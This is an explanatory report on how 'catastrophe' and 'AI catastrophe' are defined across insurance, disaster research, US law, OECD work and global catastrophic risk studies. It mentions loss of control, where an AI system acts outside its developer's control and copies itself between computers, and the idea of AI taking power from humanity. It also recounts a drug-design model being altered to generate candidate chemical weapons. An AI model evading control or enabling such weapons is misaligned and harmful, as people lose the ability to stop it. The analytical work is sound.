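# Defining catastrophe and AI catastrophe

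## What a definition of catastrophe has to settle

In the policy debate on artificial intelligence (AI), a catastrophe is a discrete event that causes a large loss of life or of economic potential. An AI catastrophe is one to which an AI system materially contributes, by accident, through misuse or by acting outside human control. The wording stays close to *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a primer in which Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describe catastrophic events as "causing large-scale losses of life or economic vitality".

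"Discrete" means that the event has an identifiable start, place and cause. An explosion at a chemical plant is discrete, but ten years of slowly worsening air are not, even if they kill more people. "Large" is vague unless someone attaches a number to it. It also has no upper limit, so the definition covers human extinction, which most authors call existential catastrophe. "Economic potential" is what an economy could have gone on to produce, so the loss from a damaged port includes the trade it would have handled during a year of repairs as well as the price of its broken cranes. "Materially" comes from law and means that the AI system played a substantial part in the harm, though perhaps not the only part. A bombing would not count as an AI catastrophe just because the bomber asked a chatbot for train times.

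### Hazard, event, harm and risk

A definition of catastrophe has to distinguish between hazard, hazardous event, harm and risk, which people often use interchangeably. The United Nations' *Report of the open-ended intergovernmental expert working group on indicators and terminology* (2016) defines a hazard as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, damage or disruption. A hazardous event is that hazard occurring in a particular place during a particular period. Harm is the loss that follows. Risk is the potential for such loss, and it depends on the hazard, the people and assets exposed to it, how vulnerable they are and their means of coping.

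When a chemical plant explodes, the stored chemicals are the hazard, the explosion is the event, and the deaths and ruined buildings are the harm. Perset and Aranda (2024) use such a plant to explain risk in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). They write that the risk is greater if the plant is in a densely populated area, because an explosion there would do more damage.

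An AI case shows the same separation. In 2022, as Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, recount, researchers took an AI system that designed medicines and altered it to favour toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within six hours it generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents. In the United Nations' terms the altered system is a hazard. No attack followed and nobody came to harm. How large the risk is depends on who could repeat the exercise and then actually make the substances, which is a separate and harder step. (Perset and Aranda use "hazard" a little differently. For them an AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to harm, near misses included, and an AI incident is one that has led to harm.)

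The distinction is useful in law because a regulator can require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk before anything has gone wrong. A clean record is only weak evidence about an event that might happen once in fifty years.

### Six choices, and how insurers made them

Anyone who writes a definition of catastrophe has to decide:

1. what counts as one event;
2. which losses to measure;
3. where to put the threshold, the number above which an event qualifies;
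4. whether deaths and money are alternatives or both necessary;
5. how close the link between the cause (here, an AI system) and the harm must be;
6. what to leave out.

A drafter who skips one of these leaves it for a judge or an official to decide later. American insurers dealt with all six long before AI became a concern. Property Claim Services (PCS), now a unit of the data company Verisk, and its predecessors have estimated catastrophe losses for the industry since 1949. According to Verisk's 2022 guide *Everything You Need to Know about PCS*, PCS assigns a catastrophe number to an event it believes is likely to cause more than $25 million in damage in the United States and to affect a significant number of policyholders and insurers.

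**One event.** It is fairly clear where a storm begins and ends, but borders complicate the matter. PCS applies each country's threshold separately. Superstorm Sandy was therefore a catastrophe in both the United States and Canada, whereas a hurricane that wrecks the American coast and then causes less than C$25 million of insured losses in Canada is a catastrophe only in the United States. Computer failures have no physical path to trace, so PCS has a separate rule that counts a series of acts as one cyber catastrophe if they share "a common source, cause, scenario, or mechanism". This is probably the better model for AI. If the same fault in one model led to a wrong dose in each of five hundred hospitals, this would be one large event under a definition with such a clause, but might be five hundred small ones without it. Perset and Aranda chose the phrase "event, circumstance or series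 of events" for a similar reason, so that smaller incidents could add up to a serious one.

**Losses.** PCS counts insured damage to homes, vehicles and commercial property, along with some losses from interruption, such as a closed shop's lost income, but it does not count deaths. It examined the 2019 suicide bombings in Sri Lanka, which killed more than 250 people, but did not designate them because the insured loss was not going to reach $25 million. Excluding such attacks makes sense for a service that helps insurers set money aside and send out adjusters, but it would be strange in a public safety law. A definition that does count people also has to specify which people, such as only the dead or also the seriously injured. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people and seriously injured 5,800, so it would meet a threshold of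 50 deaths or serious injuries but not one of 50 deaths.

**Threshold.** The American threshold of $25 million is a convention. Claims Journal (2005) reported it in January 2005 and Verisk still lists it, so after two decades of inflation, smaller storms now qualify. Verisk's threshold for Japan is $2 billion. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) draws on a 2011 assessment in which the US Department of Homeland Security and other agencies identified the losses that make a "national-level event". The threshold was $1 billion for a cyberattack against data, and the highest economic threshold was $1.4 billion. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reserves "catastrophic" for widespread harm on the order of several million deaths, or for severe disruption of the global social and political order. Because the word can describe either a bad hailstorm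 or millions of deaths, two people who disagree about the chance of an AI catastrophe may simply have different thresholds in mind.

**All conditions or any one.** PCS requires an event to meet three conditions, which Verisk executive Harry White lists in the trade publication Artemis' *How PCS integrates Contributor, Verisk, and Public Data to define industry losses*: a loss above $25 million, an effect on most of the insurance market, and a significant number of claims. A refinery fire that costs a single insurer $900 million therefore doesn't qualify. The working definition of catastrophe joins life and economic potential with "or". So does California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI models, whose threshold is harm to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. Under "or", a payments failure that kills nobody can qualify. If a law required both, it would exclude a poison attack that killed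 thousands without damaging any buildings.

**The link to the cause.** For weather, the link is rarely in doubt. PCS lists the perils it covers, including hurricanes, hail, earthquakes and explosions, and the damage has to result from one of them. Its cyber rule requires a direct effect from the access, use or operation of a computer system or data. Perset and Aranda require only that an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" the harm. Such a loose test suits a database of incidents, where missing a case is worse than including a doubtful one. As a test for catastrophe it would include too much, because in an economy that runs on AI software almost any disaster could be linked to some model. Requiring AI to be the sole cause would exclude too much, since people nearly always contribute too. A test of material contribution lies between the two, but each case would involve an argument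 over what "substantial" means.

**Exclusions.** PCS leaves out uninsured property, publicly owned property, crops, aircraft and losses covered by the federal flood insurance programme, so its total for a flood can be much smaller than the damage residents see. Two other exclusions matter more for AI. The United Nations excludes armed conflict from the term "hazard", and PCS's definition of terrorism does not cover people who act for a state. A definition of AI catastrophe with both exclusions would omit one of the cases that most concern Drexel and Withers, an accidental exchange of weapons that begins in an AI-enabled command system.

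### Property damage, lost output and lost market value

In the monetary half of the definition, "a loss of $1 billion" can mean at least three things. The first is direct economic loss, which the United Nations defines as the value of destroyed physical assets and describes as nearly equivalent to physical damage. The second is indirect economic loss, a decline in value added, which is the value of what firms produce minus the cost of what they buy to produce it. The third is a fall in market value, the price that investors put on a company.

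In a hypothetical case, faulty control software wrecks $200 million worth of cranes at a port. During the repairs, the port and the factories that depend on it produce $900 million less in value added, and shares in the port's owner lose $1.5 billion. Under a $1 billion threshold that counts only property damage, the event is not a catastrophe. If lost output also counts but the fall in share value does not, the total is $1.1 billion and the event qualifies.

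The fall in the share price would pass the threshold by itself, but it is a poor measure of the damage. A share price reflects expected future profits, so the fall already includes much of the repair bill and the lost trade, and adding it to them would count the same damage twice. The price may also recover within a month, even if the cranes are still broken. However, the United Nations lists a "negative impact on stock market prices" among indirect losses. A fall in the market can also cause damage later if firms that can no longer raise money cut their production, and that lost production belongs under economic potential.

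A 2013 United Nations disaster report on PreventionWeb lists a wider effect beyond lost output: the market share a business loses when its clients go to competitors. This loss to the business is mostly a transfer within the economy as a whole. Economic potential shrinks only by the amount that nobody else replaces.

Direct losses are the easiest to verify because they usually occur during the event or within hours of it. Indirect losses come later, sometimes far away, and may be impossible to measure. A drafter who wants a test that courts can apply will therefore tend to define catastrophe by property damage. But software can halt a great deal of activity without damaging property, so such a definition may miss the kind of economic harm that an AI system is most likely to cause.

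### Accident, misuse and loss of control

In an accident, the system fails or its operators make a mistake, and nobody intends the harm. In misuse, someone deliberately uses the system to cause harm, and it may work exactly as that person wishes. In a loss of control, an AI system acts outside its developer's or user's control and is hard to stop.

Classifications differ. Hendrycks and colleagues treat the three separately, as malicious use, organisational risks and rogue AIs, and add a fourth source of risk, the AI race, in which competition pushes companies and states to deploy unsafe systems. The race is better understood as a condition that makes the other three more likely than as another type of event. According to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes loss of control as a malfunction, alongside invented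 facts and flawed code. This grouping has some logic, since no one wanted the outcome in either case. But an operator can normally switch off a program that gives bad medical advice, while loss of control means that switching the system off has become difficult, so the harm may keep growing after people have noticed it.

The categories also overlap. Hendrycks and colleagues list the deliberate release of uncontrolled AI agents as malicious use, but such a case would begin as misuse and continue as loss of control. A definition that covers only one route to harm is open to disputes over whether such cases count. PCS avoids these disputes for computer failures by including both malicious acts and accidental consequences. Perset and Aranda avoid them by covering the "development, use or malfunction" of a system and treating misuse, intentional or not, as a form of use.

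### What the definition is for

Drexel and Withers wanted to set the scope of a debate. They thought that two louder arguments, one about bias and discrimination today and one about extinction, were drawing attention away from catastrophic risks. A phrase like "large-scale", with no number attached, is good enough for that purpose because readers can tell what kind of event is under discussion without having to classify marginal cases. The same phrase would work poorly in a legal duty, because a company that faces penalties has to know beforehand which risks it must assess.

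Emergency planners don't need to be as precise about blame. A figure such as the $1.4 billion in the Homeland Security assessment marks the size at which a loss becomes a national matter, and the response is much the same whether a hacker or a software fault caused the loss.

A power that a government may use only after a catastrophe, such as an order to shut down a model, needs a test that officials can apply within hours. Loss figures come too late for this, since PCS generally publishes even its preliminary estimate about two weeks after an event, and its final figure for Hurricane Katrina took about 24 months. This is one reason to do as PCS does and designate catastrophes by judging what an event is *likely* to cause. A forecasting question ("Will an AI catastrophe occur before 2030?") can be settled later, but both sides of a bet have to accept the answer. A crude number and a named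 judge are more useful for this than a subtle concept. PCS's cyber rule, for example, leaves the decision to the "sole judgment of PCS".

Researchers who want to prove theorems need a different kind of definition. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) compare an AI agent's results with two reference values, rather than counting deaths or dollars. One is the value attained if no agent is deployed. The other is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences, which is typically far worse. They interpret catastrophic performance as the agent undoing benefits that earlier human activity had produced. This lets them distinguish mathematically between a disappointing agent and a ruinous one, but it would not help an official decide whether a particular power cut was a catastrophe.

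People can also use a definition for purposes it wasn't designed for. Insurers first used PCS's loss estimates to set reserves and classify events consistently. Artemis reports that the same estimates now trigger catastrophe bonds, whose buyers can lose their money when a disaster is large enough, and that both sides of these deals want to know exactly how PCS calculates them. A new use sometimes changes the definition itself. When PCS began to estimate terrorism losses for the US market in 2005, it lowered its threshold for them from $25 million to $5 million, the amount in the federal law on terrorism insurance.

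## Catastrophe as an event that exceeds the capacity to respond

Insurers classify an event by the size of the loss. In *Catalyzing Crisis*, the 2024 report they wrote for CNAS, Drexel and Withers classify it by how well a state can respond. They describe four levels:

| Level | Response |
|---|---|
| Emergency | Local authorities manage the crisis. |
| Disaster | Regional authorities manage the crisis. |
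| Catastrophe | The highest levels of the state have to respond, and at first they cannot manage the effects or they manage them badly. |
| Existential event | The event threatens to overwhelm every state, and civilisation collapses for good or humanity dies out. |

A hypothetical fault in the software that controls how much chlorine is added to drinking water could reach any of the first three levels. If it affects one town, local engineers can close a valve and hand out bottled water, so it is an emergency. If it affects twenty towns, the regional government has to send tankers, so it is a disaster. If it affects most of the country at once, the national government takes charge but has far too few tankers. This would be a catastrophe if many people died or the economy suffered badly.

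Drexel and Withers combine a test of response with a test of loss. A false missile warning that sends a president to a bunker for an hour isn't a catastrophe if nobody dies and trade goes on as usual. The word "initially" in their phrase "initially unmanageable or mismanaged" allows for a later recovery, so an event can still be a catastrophe if the state regains control in the third week. "Mismanaged" extends the definition to events that a better-prepared government could have contained. Nathan Paxton of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security think tank, credits the economists Amartya Sen and Jean Drèze with a similar point, that most of the human effects of natural disasters can be traced to policy choices.

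### The distinction in disaster research

Disaster researchers made a similar distinction long before anyone applied it to AI. Enrico Quarantelli, the founding director of the Disaster Research Center at the University of Delaware, argued in *Emergencies, Disasters and Catastrophes Are Different Phenomena* (2000) that the differences between the three should affect how people plan for and manage a crisis. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, he explained the differences again in *Catastrophes Are Different from Disasters*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council.

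He first argues that a disaster is more than a big emergency, because organisations have to work differently. At one large plant fire in Canada, 348 organisations turned up, including 31 fire departments and 41 churches, hospitals and schools. In a disaster, hospitals give each patient less individual care and concentrate on spreading the injured across the available wards. Public agencies may take over private vehicles and buildings without following the normal procedures.

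A catastrophe changes the work again, in at least six ways:

1. It damages most or all of a community's buildings. Hurricane Hugo destroyed or badly damaged more than 90 percent of the homes on St. Croix, so people could not move in with relatives nearby. The Mexico City earthquake of 1985, a major disaster, destroyed less than 2 percent of the city's housing.
2. Local officials cannot do their usual jobs. The 2004 tsunami killed practically all the medical staff in some Indonesian towns.
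3. Nearby communities cannot help. Small cities in Mississippi would normally have expected aid from New Orleans, but Katrina had flooded 80 percent of it.
4. Most everyday activities stop at the same time. By contrast, 12,000 people went to the horse races as usual on the afternoon of the 1994 Northridge earthquake in Los Angeles.
5. National media cover the event more heavily and for longer, and they check stories less carefully, so rumours spread further.
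6. The most senior national politicians have to take part directly, where in a disaster a symbolic visit is often enough.

The loss of outside help is probably the most important of these. A normal disaster plan relies on an undamaged nearby region to send ambulances, beds and police officers. If that region needs them too, expanding the plan does not help. According to the SSRC essay, individuals behave much the same in disasters and catastrophes. They seldom panic, households evacuate together and neighbours help one another. Organisations do worse in a catastrophe because they take longer to assess the situation, exchange less accurate information and find it harder to coordinate.

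A guest on a Columbia Public Health podcast describes the levels more simply. An emergency, such as a house fire, can be handled by following a procedure. A disaster overwhelms the local system, which then has to call for outside help. In a catastrophe, that outside help fails too. The guest gives Hurricane Sandy as an example of a disaster, although PCS counted the same storm as a catastrophe because its insured losses were high enough.

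### The "catastrophic incident" in US law

The U.S. Code (*6 USC 701*) defines a "catastrophic incident" as any natural disaster, act of terrorism or other man-made disaster that causes "extraordinary levels of casualties or damage or disruption" that severely affect the population, infrastructure, environment, economy, national morale or government functions in an area. According to the Code's notes, Congress enacted this definition on 4 October 2006, a little over a year after Hurricane Katrina.

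An accident with an AI system could qualify as a man-made disaster, so the law applies to AI without mentioning it. The law doesn't set a numerical threshold or mention the capacity to respond. An event that caused extraordinary damage would therefore count as a catastrophic incident even if the government coped well, whereas Drexel and Withers would classify it lower.

Emergency planners have filled this gap. The Washington Statewide Catastrophic Incident Planning Team (2016) adopted the federal definition and added five characteristics, most of which concern capacity. In a catastrophe, many first responders cannot carry out the initial response because they have lost too many people, vehicles or buildings. The need for aid greatly exceeds the aid still available, and neighbouring areas have none to spare. Officials take several days to find out what has happened. The team also accepted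 Quarantelli's distinction in full. In its summary, state and federal governments may send supplies before anyone formally requests them, because the people who would normally ask may be unable to.

### The OECD's "AI disaster"

The OECD paper by Perset and Aranda gives a draft definition of an AI disaster as a serious AI incident that disrupts a community or society and "may test or exceed its capacity to cope, using its own resources". They took the idea of capacity to cope from the United Nations' disaster office and the Red Cross. According to *Name it to tame it*, an article on the OECD's AI website, experts and policymakers deliberated for more than 18 months over the set of definitions.

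The OECD's threshold is much lower than CNAS's. If an AI scheduling system failed at a town's only hospital, causing a death or serious harm to patients, and the town had to borrow ambulances from the next county, the failure could be an AI disaster under the OECD definition because the town's own resources fell short. Drexel and Withers would call it an emergency or at most a disaster, because the region coped. The word "test" in the OECD definition lowers the threshold further, since a community that only just manages by itself also qualifies. The OECD sets no upper limit, so its "AI disaster" covers everything from the hospital failure to the collapse of a country. "AI disaster" and "AI catastrophe" are therefore not synonyms.

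The two definitions also cover different losses. Perset and Aranda's serious incidents include grave violations of human rights and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, which in some countries includes elections. An AI system that wrecked a national election could therefore cause an AI disaster without killing anyone or reducing economic output. Drexel and Withers require large losses of life or economic vitality, so they would exclude this case unless it led to such losses, for example through riots or a financial panic.

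### Between everyday harm and extinction

Drexel and Withers use the four levels to narrow the debate, partly by setting aside bias and discrimination. These harms are common, and Hoffmann (2025) reports in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* that AI harm incidents have surged in recent years. A hiring program that rejects qualified women does real damage, but courts, regulators and the employer can deal with it without a national emergency response. Leaving such harms out of a definition of catastrophe is reasonable as long as nobody concludes that they are unimportant.

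At the other extreme, Drexel and Withers exclude extinction and the permanent collapse of civilisation. People often use "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably. *Catalyzing Crisis* cites the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries affirmed in 2023 that AI could produce "catastrophic" harms. A later paper, *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), identifies a "Catastrophic Conception" of AI safety, in which the field is concerned mainly or only with catastrophic harms from future systems. One of the paper's examples refers to a threat to the survival of the human species, which Drexel and Withers would call existential.

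Some definitions separate catastrophic risk from existential risk, but *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* treats existential risk as a subset of catastrophic risk, and this report's working definition also has no upper limit. A forecast of a 5 percent chance of "catastrophe" may therefore or may not include the chance of extinction, depending on the definition, and someone who adds a separate figure for extinction could count it twice.

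Drexel and Withers have three reasons for concentrating on the middle of the range. They consider catastrophic risks less speculative than existential ones, they think AI is closer to the capabilities that would cause them, and many of the risks are variants of problems that the US government already treats as priorities. Their main examples are a biological attack, a financial meltdown and an accidental exchange of weapons. Each could exceed a state's capacity for a different reason:

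- AI tools could speed up the production of a biological weapon. An infectious disease can break out in many places at once and make doctors and nurses ill, so that regions have no staff or supplies to lend one another.
- AI trading systems could set off a financial meltdown. If many firms' programs react to falling prices by selling, each sale lowers the price again, and most of the damage may occur before officials can agree to halt trading.
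- An AI-enabled command system could start an exchange of weapons that nobody intended. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) explains that military AI lets forces act faster but leaves less time for human judgement. Commanders may then follow a recommendation without waiting for a detailed analysis.

Other papers give different examples. *Dark Speculation* (2025) has four categories, none of them finance: biological risks, military escalation, interference with transport, and attacks on or failures of the power supply. Defining catastrophe as an event that exceeds the capacity to respond does not by itself produce a list of likely catastrophes, because that also requires knowing where people use AI and what would happen if it failed there.

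### Four dimensions of safety, and the view from 2024

Drexel and Withers acknowledge that they cannot accurately predict the most likely AI catastrophes. They describe four dimensions of AI safety that shape the risk instead:

- new capabilities, including latent ones that a system has but nobody has yet noticed;
- technical safety challenges, such as loss of control or inputs that an attacker designs to make a system fail;
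- the integration of AI into complex systems, where operators may trust it too much or lose the skills to work without it;
- the conditions of AI development, such as competition between companies or states and too little spending on safety research.

Even highly trained pilots can place too much trust in an automated system, a problem known as automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses Airbus and Boeing aircraft to show that interface design can contribute to this bias. Drexel and Withers expect catastrophes to come mostly from a combination of several such problems, and argue that AI catastrophes are especially likely to originate in China.

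In June 2024 they judged that the AI systems of the time did not yet change catastrophic risk in any one domain "to a significant degree", at least in any obvious way, and that the use of AI in high-risk domains was mostly at an early stage. These judgements are too old to be evidence about the systems of late 2026.

One important change is the attention to AI agents, which people allow to act on their own. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, written for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) says that agents might supplement or even replace human actors. A chatbot that explains a dangerous procedure still needs someone to carry it out, but an agent with access to the right accounts or machines might not. This makes the technical dimension more pressing than it was in 2024, but it does not affect the four levels, which rank events rather than models.

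### Objections to the capacity test

The same event can be a disaster in one country and a catastrophe in another. Suppose an engineered virus makes 50,000 people seriously ill in a large, rich country and the same number in a small, poor one. If the rich country finds enough hospital beds by moving patients between regions and the poor one runs out within days, only the poor country has had a catastrophe. An essay on crisis management from Harvard's Belfer Center notes that an event may be catastrophic for a locality but only a crisis for the nation. The Washington planners recognise that an event may be catastrophic for one tribal nation or local government and not for another, so they define catastrophe from the perspective of the whole state.

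Naming the state in question removes the ambiguity but leaves a harder problem, which is that the definition can exclude events that kill many people. A very capable government might lose 20,000 people in an attack and still respond well from the first hour. On a strict reading of Drexel and Withers, this was not a catastrophe, since the effects were neither unmanageable nor mismanaged, though few of the bereaved would agree. It seems better to treat a failed response as a common sign of catastrophe than as a necessary condition for one.

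A failed response also makes it harder to say what caused a catastrophe. An AI system might shut down a fuel pipeline for two days, which the country could easily tolerate. If ministers then impose a badly designed rationing scheme that stops food deliveries for a month, their mismanagement turns the event into a catastrophe. Whether it is an *AI* catastrophe depends on whether the shutdown still counts as a substantial part of the harm, and the four levels cannot be used to decide that.

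Capacity changes over time too. In *Extreme Crises* (2011), an earlier CNAS publication, Cronin and Burton warned that US policymakers had not planned for crises in quick succession or fully considered how limited money and stretched military forces would affect the response. A cyberattack that a government could manage in a quiet month might overwhelm it during a hurricane. Governments can also learn from a failure. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) says the WannaCry attacks of 2017, in which malicious software locked computers and demanded payment, led to stronger national cyber authorities. An identical attack today might therefore rank lower than it did in 2017. But governments may not learn, even from a severe disaster. Hurricane Katrina killed more than 1,300 people, yet experts at an event covered in ASU News' *20 years after Katrina, experts say divides in disaster preparedness,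 recovery persist* (2025) said that the United States had still failed to prepare for future disasters.

AI can weaken or strengthen the capacity to respond. Drexel and Withers point out that AI tools could degrade the information that the public relies on, which would make a crisis harder to manage even if AI played no part in starting it. Under a test of material contribution, a natural disaster could then count as an AI catastrophe, for example if fabricated evacuation orders sent thousands of people towards a flood. Emergency managers can also use AI. RAND's *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (2026) surveys the products available to support their work across the United States. If such products help, a future event may have to be larger to count as a catastrophe.

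A definition that depends on how well a state responds also cannot be applied early enough for an emergency power such as an order to shut down a model. Nobody can know that a state has mismanaged an event until it has begun to respond, and the Washington team expects the first reports to be fragmentary and contradictory. Perset and Aranda partly avoid this problem by defining a "serious AI hazard" as an event that could plausibly lead to an AI disaster. This definition can be applied beforehand, but it is very broad, because it includes any event that could plausibly lead to one that may test a community's capacity.

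Without a numerical threshold, it is harder to settle which events qualify. Drexel and Withers refer to the response that an event "requires", which is sensible because the response it gets is partly a political choice. A government can leave an accident to regional officials to play it down, or send the president to look decisive. But two competent officials could still disagree about what the event required.

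Disaster researchers developed the distinction between disasters and catastrophes mainly from storms and earthquakes. A financial meltdown leaves houses, fire stations and hospitals standing, so it does not meet the first of Quarantelli's six criteria even if it puts millions of people out of work. In the SSRC essay, he says he has mostly discussed events in which people share the aim of recovering, not riots or terrorist attacks, in which some people intend harm. He knew of no researcher who had worked out whether some of those attacks might be catastrophes, although officials often seemed to think of biological or nuclear terrorism that way. A biological attack is one of the central cases for Drexel and Withers, so Quarantelli's research supports their general idea better than this example.

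### Why planners still need to know about capacity

The best reply to these objections is that a planner needs to know when the existing plan will stop working, which a count of deaths or dollars does not show. Ordinary hospitals may cope with an event that kills 2,000 people across a continent, but outsiders have to take over when an event kills 2,000 people in one city and disables its hospitals. The planner has to arrange in advance who these outsiders are, who will command them and whether they may set off before the city asks. The definition's dependence on local conditions is awkward in a law but useful in planning, because each government has to examine its own weak points to apply it.

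Capacity also depends on whether responders recognise the problem. Howitt and Leonard, in a working paper on the lessons of Katrina, call many emergencies "routine", meaning predictable enough for responders to prepare for, even if they are very demanding. Katrina was unusual enough to require improvisation. A first large failure of an AI system would probably be unfamiliar in the same sense. Firefighters have procedures for a burning warehouse, but few governments have had practice responding to a fault that appears in thousands of organisations at once because they all use the same model. An event that causes moderate direct losses could then overwhelm responders because nobody knows which office should act.

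Governments can build some of this capacity before the event. Chatham House recommends that they draft agreements on AI in advance, so they do not have to negotiate from scratch during a crisis, and that they set up channels for experts and diplomats to share information. Drexel and Withers want the United States to become more resilient to AI catastrophes that begin abroad, where it may have no control over the system involved.

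A planner can use capacity in this way without making it the whole definition. *The Loss of Control Playbook* separates severity, which is how many people an event affects and how badly, from persistence, which is how difficult the harm is to interrupt. An explosion that kills thousands in a second is severe, but it is over before anyone can interrupt it. A program that copies itself between computers may have done little damage so far and still be very hard to stop. A single scale might rank the two equally, even though responding to the explosion takes surgeons and responding to the program takes engineers who can disconnect networks.

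## Catastrophe on a global scale

A power failure that overwhelmed the Belgian government could count as a catastrophe under Drexel and Withers's definition, even if it did not disrupt life in Brazil. Researchers who study global catastrophic risk would not count it, because they focus on events that seriously harm or set back human civilisation worldwide. Their thresholds are far higher than those of insurers or emergency planners.

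### From ten million deaths to a tenth of humanity

*Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) gives the best-known threshold, which is a wide range. An event that kills 10,000 people or does $10 billion of damage is too small to be a global catastrophe, while one that kills 10 million people or does $10 trillion of damage is large enough. The book leaves open the cases in between, such as an engineered disease that killed 300,000 people. Later authors often cite only the upper figures, as Baum (2009) did in his review of the book, which makes the boundary look sharper than it was.

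The monetary part of the threshold has become easier to meet over time, much like the insurers' $25 million. Ten trillion dollars was about a sixth of the world's annual output in 2008 and is less than a tenth of it now.

A death count alone isn't enough to define a global catastrophe either. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, point out that cancer kills about 10 million people a year and cardiovascular disease more than 20 million. Since the threshold does not seem to be meant for these, they infer that it applies to new events with a sudden onset. The word "discrete" sets the same limit in the working definition of catastrophe. Bostrom and Cirkovic recognised that leaving out familiar causes of death has a drawback, and thought it would be perverse if research on possible catastrophes drew attention away from the ones already happening.

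Many researchers now use a much higher threshold, the death of a tenth of the world's population. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), a briefing for the United Nations' disaster office, adopts this threshold but also counts changes in humanity's future course and requires that recovery remain possible. Stauffer and colleagues admit that 10 percent is arbitrary and call it a kind of shorthand for the scale researchers have in mind. Other researchers have proposed 25 percent together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food, to separate unprecedented catastrophes from those people have already lived through.

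A tenth of humanity is now about 820 million people, so the newer threshold is some 80 times as high as the older one of 10 million deaths. Stauffer and colleagues put the death toll of Covid-19 at 6 to 20 million. The upper estimate makes it a global catastrophe by the 2008 figures, while the lower one does so only if the damage reached $10 trillion. Both fall far short of the ten-percent criterion. Stauffer and colleagues write that a global catastrophe would have to be at least 100 times larger than Covid-19, but this holds only for the lower estimates; with 20 million deaths, the multiple is about 40. The influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920 also meets the older threshold but not the newer one, since even 50 million deaths, a common estimate, was less than 3 percent of the people then alive.

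The ten-percent criterion also needs a time limit, which critics say it lacks. Roughly 60 million people die every year, so deaths equal to a tenth of humanity occur about every 13 years without any catastrophe.

### The 2022 Act

Congress defined global catastrophic risk and existential risk without numbers in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which became law in December 2022. The definitions are now in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* (2022). The Act defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction.

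The Act also defines "global catastrophic and existential threats", oddly broadly, as threats that may lead to the systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure, *or* to significant harm to human civilisation. The part about infrastructure does not mention more than one country. An AI-assisted attack that destroyed only the American power grid could therefore be a global catastrophic threat under the Act without setting back civilisation globally.

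The Act's examples include pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and "intentional or accidental threats" from emerging technologies, but they do not mention AI by name. The quoted phrase clearly covers misuse and accidents. Loss of control would presumably count as accidental, since the developer did not want it.

The Act also covers the capacity to respond. Congress took the older definition of a catastrophic incident and added that it *may* include an incident that could rapidly exceed the resources of state and local authorities. An incident can therefore be catastrophic even if it would not exceed those resources.

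The Act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk. The Secretary must report to Congress within a year and then every ten years, an interval that is sensible for supervolcanoes but much too long for AI.

### How RAND placed AI beside pandemics and nuclear war

Willis and colleagues carried out the assessment at RAND, at the request of FEMA and the science directorate of the Department of Homeland Security. They reviewed published research on six hazards. They started from the Act's definitions but interpreted them broadly, since they thought that deaths alone could not settle whether something was a catastrophe. An event might kill few people and still destabilise government so badly that civil society came to a halt. They therefore looked at four kinds of consequence:

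- deaths, on a scale from "millions or fewer" to "billions or more";
- damage to the ecosystems that people depend on;
- disruption of economies and governments;
- reduced human capability, meaning losses in things such as bodily health and control over one's surroundings.

They used the threshold of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion alongside these measures. They also counted slow-building harm as a global catastrophe, but the working definition does not include it.

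The six hazards are very hard to compare:

| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Impact of an asteroid about 3 km across | About once in 10 million years | Geological record and astronomical observations |
| Supervolcano eruption | About once in 15,000 years | Clear evidence that eruptions happen, much less on when and where |
| Global warming of more than 4°C | Below 1 percent | Good for the near term, weaker for later decades |
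| Nuclear war this century | Estimates range from negligible to over 80 percent | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones |
| Severe pandemic | Rising for natural outbreaks, no single figure | Strong for natural outbreaks, slight for laboratory accidents and engineered diseases |
| AI-enabled catastrophe | "Deeply uncertain" | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

"Deeply uncertain" is a technical term meaning that analysts do not know, or cannot agree on, how the main causes interact, how probable the outcomes are or how to value them. This is one reason Willis and colleagues declined to compare the hazards mainly by probability. A probability estimated from craters and one estimated from opinions about software would look alike in a table, even though the evidence behind them is very different.

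They treated AI differently from the other five because, unlike an asteroid, it has no physical effect of its own. They argue that AI makes other dangers worse. It can do so by helping people who want to cause a catastrophe, or by steering an important system towards something its owners did not want.

They describe several routes to nuclear war. A badly designed AI system in nuclear command could set off a weapon that nobody meant to use, but they consider this the least likely route. They think AI is much more likely to contribute to a human mistake, for example by wrongly reporting an incoming attack so that a leader orders retaliation. A government might also strike first if it wrongly believed that AI and better sensors let it find and destroy all of an enemy's weapons. Their concern about pandemics is that AI could help someone design a dangerous agent, although that person would still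 have to make it in a laboratory.

Overall, they concluded that global catastrophic risk had been increasing and would probably continue to increase over the next decade. They were less definite about AI, listing its risk as increasing in one table but writing in the summary that the uncertainties make the change hard to determine. They saw too little evidence that AI would add enough to existing hazards to cause a global catastrophe in the period they considered, and no compelling evidence that AI could take power from humanity within 30 years.

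These sceptical judgements deserve little weight today. Willis and colleagues wrote when GPT-4 was a leading model, and a lack of evidence about a new technology is not evidence that it is safe. They themselves warn readers not to mistake low confidence for low probability.
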